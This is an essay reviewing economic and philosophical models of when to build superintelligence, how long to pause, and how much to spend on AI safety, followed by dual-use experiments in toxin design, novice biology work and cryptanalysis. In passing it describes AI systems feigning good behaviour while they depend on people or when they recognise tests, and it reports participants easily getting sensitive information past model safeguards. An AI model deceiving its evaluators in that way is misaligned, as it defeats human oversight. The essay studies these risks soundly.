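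Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, work out when the equivalence holds. In their model, each person has a yearly chance *m* of dying individually, and humanity has a yearly chance *M* of going extinct. A completely selfish person discounts the future by roughly *m* + *M* and has no reason to care which of the two kills them. But if births replace deaths, a family line's discount rate is just *M*, because children can survive a parent's death but not extinction, so the equivalence fails for anyone who cares about their descendants.

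With a population of 8.2 billion, a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of a tenth of humanity both involve 820 million expected deaths. In the second case, 7.4 billion people would be left and the population would recover in about thirteen years at the 2025 growth rate, whereas it would never recover from extinction.

Jones's planner counts future people, but his model still treats the certain loss of a tenth of the population as exactly as bad as a 10% chance of extinction. Later generations in the model are always proportional to the present one, so losing a tenth of the population now means a tenth fewer people in every later century. Real populations can recover from disasters. If they do, the certain loss reduces the number of future people by far less than a tenth, and the 10% chance of extinction is much worse. This objection is strongest against the cutoffs of 25% to 30%,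 which depend on accepting a risk of extinction in exchange for fewer deaths from other causes.

Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 820 million people. This probably makes the planner too willing to risk extinction, because most people place some value on humanity's continuing. Someone who placed no value on it could reasonably prefer the 10% risk, since it leaves a 90% chance that nobody dies, whereas the certain loss of 820 million people would leave almost everyone in mourning.

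### The value of waiting

Jones's simple model assumes that growth stops once the AI is switched off, and in neither of his models can the planner wait until AI is safer. Houlden drops both assumptions. If the economy grows at 10% a year while the AI runs and 2% after it is switched off, and utility is nearly logarithmic, the best period of use can shrink from 37 years to 15. In other cases the planner would no longer run the AI at all, although the effect is modest when AI growth is very fast.

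Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI growth of 30%. The pause improves welfare only if utility has relatively little curvature and either the planner discounts the future lightly or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future. In the other cases, delaying growth reduces welfare by more than the added safety increases it.

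When the planner could choose the length of the pause, the best choice in many of Houlden's original results was not to pause. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction explaining that the code had found a local optimum rather than the best overall choice. New code finds that some pause is optimal in cases where the table had shown zero, so the original post understates the case for pausing. Houlden also warns that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people use the time for safety work.

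A pause could also be valuable because of what people learn during it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. Some industries that adopt it won't be able to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that the technology is disastrous. In the paper's numerical example, that chance starts at 20%, and if the technology is disastrous, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8% by Bayes's rule.

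The planner should therefore start with the least dangerous industries and add the others slowly. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption is slower for the faster-growing technology because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows along with the technology's power, and because a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Private firms adopt too quickly in the model because they bear only part of the damage, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the riskiest industries until it has proved reasonably safe.

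The disasters in Acemoglu and Lensman's model are ones the economy survives, such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. Extinction would strengthen the reason for waiting, because it is completely irreversible. But it weakens the argument about learning, because if an AI would behave well for as long as it needed people's cooperation, as Bostrom fears, years without a disaster would be poor evidence of safety. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same rate however little it uses the technology, though they admit that early use might in practice teach more or raise the danger.

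### Is standing still safe?

Waiting looks attractive partly because these models assume that a world without new AI has no extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, dispute that assumption. If existing technology already carries some risk, stagnation would prolong it indefinitely. At a constant extinction risk of 0.2% a year, humanity would have a 14% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. Humanity can hope for a long future only if the present danger is temporary, a "time of perils".

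If technology poses a fixed annual risk of extinction until humanity reaches safety, faster progress raises the chance of survival by shortening the dangerous period. Suppose the risk is 0.2% a year and the period lasts a century. The chance of surviving it is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. If progress goes twice as fast, the period lasts 50 years and the chance rises to about 90%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect eventual safety. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so a sensible planner would spend a growing share of income on protection. Risk would first rise with wealth and then fall, as pollution has sometimes done. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk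 is typically positive and could easily be high.

The argument is convincing against permanent stagnation but much weaker as a case for speeding up AI. It applies to danger that comes from living with a technology, but some danger may come from inventing it, as when a laboratory switches on a system whose goals nobody knows. If each such experiment carries a fixed chance of disaster, running the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, and never running them would remove it.

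The result also requires all technologies, including safety measures, to speed up together. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of long-term survival drops from positive to zero. People who want to slow AI usually fear this kind of imbalance, in which capabilities advance faster than the research that makes them safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that faster growth can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough.

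*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models safety research directly. A company divides its computing power between serving customers, developing more capable AI and doing safety research. The scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI if the last stretch of development runs at full speed for 18 months. The company begins with safety research alone and follows the same development path later. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so a company that starts development a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving much more for safety research.

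This plan lowers the risk from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. If the research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the version with the smallest loss needs seven and a half months of learning, and customers lose 4.1%. Nobody has measured that productivity, which Gan calls the central unknown. If it is less than about 57% of what the scenario assumes, no plan could keep both the risk under the scenario's monthly ceiling and the delay under a year.

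Losing control can include outcomes other than extinction, so Gan's percentages can't be compared directly with Jones's cutoffs. If the 8% were all extinction risk, a planner with γ = 2 who expected only faster growth would reject it, but one who also expected mortality to halve would accept it.

### What to spend on safety

If AI development goes ahead, a planner can still decide how much to spend on making it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million and multiplies this by a 1% risk of death to get $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of American GDP per head, which is about $85,000. Spread over ten to twenty years, it would be 5% to 10% of income a year. The calculation gives no weight to future generations, and these figures don't allow for the fact that spending may not remove the whole risk.

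Jones compares this with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit that risk, which shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a danger of this size. But Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was fairly short and that it is not clear that 4% was the right amount. People could also see Covid's victims and knew that staying at home would reduce infections, whereas no one knows as reliably what would reduce the risk from AI.

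Jones tries to allow for this in his full model. In its baseline, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, well below the 5% or 10% that the median researcher gave in one survey. Safety spending could remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, and the average optimum was 8.1%. In about 65% of the runs, the optimum was at least 1% of GDP a year. In a third it was zero, mainly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

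The baseline figure of 15.8% of GDP a year looks too high by Jones's own measure. He values removing the avoidable half of the risk at 60% of one year's GDP, but spending at that rate for ten years would cost 158%. The model appears to use income per decade to calculate what spending achieves, but income per year to value lives. If it used years throughout, the first dollar spent would buy only about 42 cents' worth of expected life, and the planner would spend nothing on the baseline risk. With a 5% risk and everything else unchanged, the planner would still spend about 8% of GDP a year. Large spending is therefore justified only if the risk is several per cent or safety measures are more effective than Jones assumes.

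In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar case for spending more to reduce the combined risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Starting from Ord's estimates for the century, they put an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe at about 1% over the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. If each life is valued at $10 million, lowering that risk by a tenth of a percentage point for 340 million Americans would be worth $3.4 trillion. The risk estimates are speculative and assume that the danger is the same in every decade, but even if they were much too high, a programme costing a few billion dollars would be worth its cost, provided that it worked.

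Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives governments a better argument for reducing existential risk than appeals to future generations do. Giving overwhelming weight to people who might live later would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept them. Cost-benefit analysis counts only what people would pay for their own safety, but Shulman and Thornley estimate that following it would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

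People may still not pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner argue that people who come to believe extinction risk is high will become more impatient, because they may not live to enjoy the returns on their investments, including investments in safety. In Jones's spending model, a higher risk calls for more spending because there is more risk to remove. Their conclusions differ because Jones considers a single danger that passes after a decade, whereas Growiec and Prettner consider one that returns every year. In a companion paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find that a representative person would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and would in some cases prefer that nobody developed such AI.

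Companies that build AI have weaker reasons to spend money on safety than a planner does, because most of the people they endanger are neither their owners nor their customers. Jones suggests considering a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. Competition makes the problem worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that a higher risk of catastrophe does not stop a race when all the competitors share it, since a company that drops out can still be destroyed in a disaster caused by a rival. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer but can raise or lower the danger when it arrives. Mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public competitor would help in some of their cases. A planner who found the risk too high could stop, but a company in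 a race would need some assurance that its rivals would stop too.

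## Life-expectancy models of when to build superintelligence

In two papers published 23 years apart, Bostrom made one of the best-known arguments for putting safety before speed and then one of the most detailed arguments for building superintelligence fairly soon. The papers differ mainly in whose lives they count.

### The cost of delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with the energy that stars radiate into empty space, which a very advanced civilisation could use to support people. Bostrom uses a rough figure of 10¹³ stars for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and supposes that each star could support ten billion people, for a total of 10²³ alive at once. If each lived for about a century, every second of delay in settling the region would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If minds could run on computers, he puts the loss at about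 10²⁹ lives a second.

Despite these numbers, which seem like an overwhelming reason to hurry, Bostrom concludes that someone who wants to maximise total well-being should concentrate on reducing existential risk, even if this slows technology down. A delay loses only a small fraction of a very long future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the settled region would last a billion years, waiting ten million years would lose 1% of that time, and so, on average, would one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last only years or decades.

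According to the same paper, this reasoning fails on a person-affecting view. If nobody alive today could live to enjoy the distant future, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. But if technology might stop ageing within their lifetimes, they could miss an enormous future by dying either in a catastrophe or of old age before the technology arrived, so they would have to balance safety against speed.

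For a traditional utilitarian, one person who lives 1,400 years adds no more to total welfare than twenty people who live 70 years each, if all the years are equally good. The philosophy paper *Life Extension versus Replacement* (2008) explains that on theories of this kind, the choice between extending lives and replacing people depends only on which produces more welfare. The case for hurrying to save people now alive therefore needs a reason to care about those people in particular.

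### Surgery or Russian roulette

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view and calculates the balance. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can expect to live several more months. Bypass surgery might kill the patient, but success would bring many healthy years. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon, but might die first.

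The simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that constant rate a person would live another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises average remaining life when

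(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Better lives raise the cutoffs further:

| Years left after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Jones's planner accepted much less risk, partly because Jones only halved mortality, while this model cuts it by 97%.

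In online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on this basis would risk being highly misleading, although the headings of the paper's own tables use that word. The figure means only that, under the paper's assumptions, building superintelligence would raise average life expectancy at any lower risk. At exactly 97%, people would have a 3% chance of 1,400 years and a 97% chance of immediate death, which averages 42 years. The paper also says that its results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

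### When waiting pays

If safety research lowers the risk every year, waiting makes the launch safer, but some people will die in the meantime. Bostrom's timing model calculates the launch date that gives people alive today the longest average life.

Let *P* be the probability that a launch would kill everyone, and suppose that it falls at a relative rate of *k* a year. Each person has a yearly chance *m*₀ of dying before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, so a success is worth 1/*m*₁ more years. Waiting another year gives people that year of life and lowers the launch risk by about *kP*, but a fraction *m*₀ of them die and miss the launch. Waiting pays as long as

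1 + *kP*/*m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁

which rearranges to

*P* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

People should wait until the risk falls to this threshold, then launch. With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and *k* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%.

Suppose the risk starts at 50%. A year of waiting lowers it by about five percentage points, which adds 0.05 × 1,400 = 70 years to each person's expected life. The 1-in-40 chance of dying first reduces it by 17.5 years, so waiting is better. Once the risk has fallen to about 19%, the gain and loss from another year of waiting are both about 28 years. Reaching that point takes ln(0.50/0.194)/0.1, or about nine and a half years.

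Bostrom's appendix gives the same rule as a formula for the waiting time:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

*p*₀ is the initial risk and *r* is the rate called *k* above. He defines 10% progress as the risk falling by 10% over a full year, which makes *r* about 0.105 and the wait 9.4 years. Life expectancy with that wait would be about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch at 50% risk.

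Bostrom gives waiting times for many combinations, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The optimal wait is short when safety progress is very fast, because the danger soon passes, and often also when progress is slow, because waiting achieves little. At 1% progress a year, launching immediately is optimal in the model at a 50% risk of killing everyone.

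The model probably exaggerates how much people lose by waiting. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so that they live 40 more years on average. But most deaths come late in life, and the 63 million people who died in 2025 were only about 0.8% of the world's population. If *m*₀ is 0.77%, the threshold falls from 19% to about 6.5%, and the best wait from a 50% risk grows from nine years to about 20. That is somewhat too long, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. On Bostrom's other assumptions, the best wait is between nine and 20 years, and probably closer to 20.

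### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds assumptions one at a time. For an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, they change the result as follows, with each row keeping the assumptions above it:

| Assumption added | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 19% |
| People discount future years at 3% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
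| Extra years have diminishing value | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the 1,400 years lie centuries ahead and so count for very little. The threshold becomes (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *ρ* + *k*), where *ρ* is the discount rate.

Discounting affects the choice between now and never much more than it affects the figures in the table. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years and the 40 years about 18, so the cutoff falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on people caring as much about a year in the distant future as about next year.

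The better life would be after the launch, the shorter the optimal wait, because people spend each year of waiting in a worse life. But Bostrom shows that even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people who faced a 50% risk falling by 10% a year should still wait about three and a half years, because waiting would improve their chance of reaching that life. A large gain in quality also makes a higher discount rate shorten the wait instead of lengthening it. When life becomes twice as good, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% cuts the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

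The last row of the table allows for caution by giving each extra year of life less value than the one before. Bostrom uses a curvature of 0.26, based on studies of how people value length of life. This curvature applies to years of life, whereas the curvature in Jones's models applies to consumption. A person with this curvature would refuse a coin flip between death and twice as many years, but would accept one for about 2.6 times as many. This is fairly mild caution, and on its own it would lower the cutoff in the simplest model only from 97% to 93%.

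### The old, the poor and the young

The best launch date varies from person to person. In the threshold formula with *k* = 0.1, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should accept a launch at a risk of about 50%. Someone with a 1% chance should wait until the risk falls to about 8%. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain from a launch.

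Prioritarianism gives extra weight to helping whoever is worst off. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick can't wait and the poor have less to lose. He notes that average remaining life is shorter in poor countries than in rich ones, even though poor countries have younger populations.

Bostrom also considers the view that about 70 years make a full life and later years add little. This view would favour a longer wait, since a failed launch could deprive the young of a full life, which the old have already had. He replies that old age seems less worth prolonging because of illness, loneliness and pain, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value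 their remaining time, but it is weak evidence on whether anyone would value their nine-hundredth year as much as their thirtieth.

Bostrom identifies the worst-off by how people would fare without superintelligence. But if a launch failed, the people with the shortest lives would be the children it killed. A prioritarian who looked at how lives actually turned out could give those children priority and favor more caution.

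### A pause after the system exists

Safety research may become much more productive once researchers can study the system they are worried about. Bostrom therefore distinguishes the time until AGI exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk of launching it would be 50% without further safety work. The risk falls by 5% a year until the system is built, which brings it to 39%. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, to 27%, and at 25% a year for the next year, to 20%. After that, progress slows to 5% a year, and eventually to 2%. The best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system is built and launch when the risk is 20%.

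If people could also speed up development, the best plan in this scenario would be to build AGI immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a 26% risk of extinction. They would accept six more percentage points of risk to get the benefits five years sooner. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But if the initial risk in the same scenario is 80%, the model's best plan involves no acceleration and a pause of 2.2 years.

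Most of the recommended pauses in his main table last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes safety progress slows down. The advice to pause briefly therefore comes largely from an assumption about when safety research will become less productive, and no one has measured that for a system that doesn't exist yet.

Tests could make the pause more useful. In another version of the model, the initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has lowered the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Before the first test, their work lowers the average risk from 50% to 40%. By Bayes's rule, a pass then lowers that estimate to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%.

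The best policy is then to launch early after good test results and keep working after bad ones. In the scenario with AGI five years away, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In a scenario where AGI already exists, they shorten the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk from 15% to 17%, but people are better off on average. The model assumes that dangerous systems tend to fail the tests, but a system that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would always pass.

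Bostrom also acknowledges that nobody has the control over the launch date that he assumes in his models. A badly designed pause might push development into secret or military programmes. Computing power might accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden, more dangerous jump in AI when it ended, or a temporary halt might become a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use up its lead on safety work, since such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses that are optimal in his models.

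### Future people

Leaving out future generations changes the answer more than any of Bostrom's refinements do. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) had already weighed the danger of a launch against the existential risk humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised at how easily taking a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. Selfish actors who value their own survival would accept a higher risk, so spreading safety techniques might sometimes increase existential risk, presumably by making a launch safe enough to tempt them.

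For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, *m*₀ in the threshold formula becomes the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and *m*₁ becomes zero if a successful launch would end those dangers. With a background risk of 0.2% a year and *k* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.002/0.102, or about 2%. Starting from a 50% risk, humanity should wait about 32 years instead of nine and a half.

Even moderate concern for later generations would justify a longer wait. In Bostrom's basic example, launching after 20 years instead of 9.4 would lower the extinction risk from 19% to 6%, while reducing average life expectancy among people alive today by about a tenth, from 910 years to 813.

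In the online discussion, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can make progress on a complicated question by studying its parts separately. He studied the impersonal view separately in a 2003 paper. One critic replied that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. This objection counts against using the person-affecting view alone to choose a launch date, but not against studying what the view implies.

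Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. Like Jones's planner, the simple model then gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people. In Bostrom's model, the plan would kill them so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would approve such a plan, but anyone who wants humanity to continue has a reason to prefer it to a 97% chance of extinction.

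Bostrom replied that letting technology advance may be morally different from killing people, even if the results are equally good. He also pointed out that the second plan would leave people with extremely unequal lives. Both replies are plausible, but they rely on moral considerations that the model leaves out. If those considerations count, critics can raise others, such as a right not to be put in mortal danger.

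### What people want besides more years

A critic pointed out that people also want their children to do well, the world to continue, and the society around them to make sense. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He said the wish that the world should not end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside. He added that AI could explain the world better, and that most people already use devices whose workings they don't understand.

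The first reply depends on more symmetry than families usually have. Many parents would give up years of their own lives to protect a child, but few would want the child to face a serious risk of death for them. The calculation also leaves out grandchildren who have not been born yet.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI, thinks that the model's values are far from those of ordinary people. In *Full speed ahead!*, he imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects them to find the question absurd rather than to answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He considers it paternalistic to defend the model by saying that people are confused about what they really want, and thinks this paternalism is particularly bad when everyone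 could die as a result.

### If the extra centuries never come

Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative because it assumes no progress against accidents and other causes of death among the young. But a superintelligence might find ageing harder to stop than he expects, or its owners might keep the treatments for themselves. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the threshold for *k* = 0.1 would fall from 19% to about 7%, and the wait starting from a 50% risk would grow to about 20 years.

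Without discounting, doubt about the 1,400 years has surprisingly little effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. Suppose a successful launch had only a 10% chance of bringing them, and a 90% chance of leaving people with their present 40. Average remaining life after a success would be 176 years. Most of that average comes from the small chance of 1,400 years, and it keeps the cutoff at 77%. With 3% discounting, the cutoff would be only 7%. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would conquer ageing and also discounts the future therefore has little reason to take a large risk, at least for the sake of a longer life.

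Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence, which Bostrom accepts could considerably postpone the best launch date. If people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a launch in 50 years might be best, since waiting that long would be no deadlier than waiting less than ten years is now. He models sharp falls in mortality but, as a critic noted, doesn't estimate how likely they are. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity research had been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. That would be another reason to pause late, when AI can help the most.

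The model also assigns a value of zero to a failed launch. Bostrom observes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make a given chance of misalignment easier to accept. But the survivors might have lives worse than death, in which case zero would be too high.

### Nobody has asked the patient

Häggström's main objection is that developers would be gambling with other people's lives without asking them. He stressed the importance of informed consent in his 2025 paper *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they take the most momentous action in human history. He doesn't require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a permanent ban. He complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent and calls the omission "shockingly elitist".

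Bostrom had answered a similar complaint in the online discussion. He argued that people can study the consequences of a launch regardless of who ought to decide, just as a patient who makes the final decision about surgery can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He also expects the actual decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks the main question may be how to nudge them in a better direction.

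This defends the paper as advice, but it doesn't show that anyone may act on that advice without permission, just as showing that an operation would probably benefit someone doesn't show that a surgeon may perform it without asking.

Supporters of an early launch could reply that waiting also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to wait. Someone dying of cancer might gladly take the gamble, and a majority vote for delay would deny them the chance, which is a serious loss. But a dying patient has no right to a treatment that might kill everyone else in the hospital, and the people who want to wait did not cause the patient's cancer.

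Majority consent also has difficulties. If 60% of the world voted for a launch, 3.3 billion people might still face death against their will, and it isn't obvious why other people's votes would make that permissible. Children couldn't vote, though they have the most years to lose. The consent would also have to be informed, and nobody can yet tell voters whether the risk is closer to 1% or 50%.

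## Experiments on whether the same AI helps and harms

Researchers cannot experiment on a superintelligence, but they can test the philosophical argument's predictions on weaker systems. The argument predicts that the same skills can serve helpful and harmful ends, and that a system's skill does not determine which ends it serves. The evidence about skills is firmer than the evidence about ends, because a researcher can check whether an attack on a code works, while a model's answers about its values may not match its behaviour.

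### A drug-discovery model in reverse

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with an AI model that invented possible medicines. The model belonged to a small American company where some of the researchers worked. It scored each molecule it proposed, rewarding useful effects on the body and penalising toxicity. For a conference on the misuse of science, the researchers reversed the penalty so that toxicity raised the score. Within six hours the model had proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold, including known chemical weapons.

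To keep medicines safe, the model had to predict which molecules would be toxic, and a search for poisons needs the same prediction. The researchers changed the model's goal without changing its abilities. The model could only design molecules, but in this case being so narrow did not protect it from misuse.

The researchers made none of the molecules, and nobody knows how many of the new ones would be as toxic as the model predicted. The researchers were also professionals who knew how to run the software and interpret its results. Someone without laboratory experience might not have been able to make any of the molecules on the list.

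### Novices at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the best language models of the time along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. Participants received goals but no instructions for a set of tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

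Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. These results show no sign of a benefit, but the trial could easily have missed one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

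Other measures favoured the AI group. About 69% of its members learned to keep cells alive and growing, against 55% of the others, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and the share of participants who reached a given step was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. They estimate from all the tasks combined that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices a huge benefit, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

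The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners had trouble getting accurate answers from them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

AI made a much bigger difference when novices worked only on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology questions and programming problems, some with AI and some without. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had attempted, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices sometimes made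 the answers worse. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Both trials used models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the gap can't be explained by one trial having better models. The most likely explanation is that laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to recognise healthy cells. This counts against Joy's idea that knowledge alone could enable mass destruction, at least in biology. But a trained biologist who lacked one piece of specialist knowledge might gain far more than a beginner, and neither trial tested such people. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case, since newer models make fewer errors in biology and future ones may work with automated laboratories.

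The techniques in the laboratory trial also have peaceful uses. Gene therapists, for example, grow cells and produce modified viruses. If AI gave novices little help with building a virus, it gave them equally little help with learning to make a treatment. A model that enabled novices to master these techniques would probably help them with both.

### Breaking a code before anyone uses it

Codebreaking requires no manual skill, since an AI system can do all of it on a computer. A digital signature scheme lets a browser check that a website is genuine, and future quantum computers could break most of the schemes now in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore been running a competition for replacements. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review when the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a better way to attack it.

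According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One dropped the crucial idea as unworkable, another carried on with it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that it worked.

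The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure that HAWK relies on. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cuts the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but their keys would have to be twice as long to provide the security their designers promised, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

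Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it in late July. The designers then withdrew HAWK from the competition, according to *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026). Greg Wetmore, who writes for the security company Entrust, finds this encouraging because the review process worked. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery harmed no one.

The good outcome depended on who found the flaw and when. If criminals had found it after millions of websites had adopted HAWK, they could have forged signatures made with weak keys until everyone switched to another scheme. Anthropic says that researchers need to decide how to react if a model breaks a system that people already rely on.

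The HAWK result was probably not luck. The Hacker News (2026) reports that researchers tested five models on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 codebreaking tasks. The models broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to 12 of the full-strength schemes in a harder group. Still, Anthropic chose which discoveries to publish and describes these as its strongest, so they are weak evidence of how often such searches fail.

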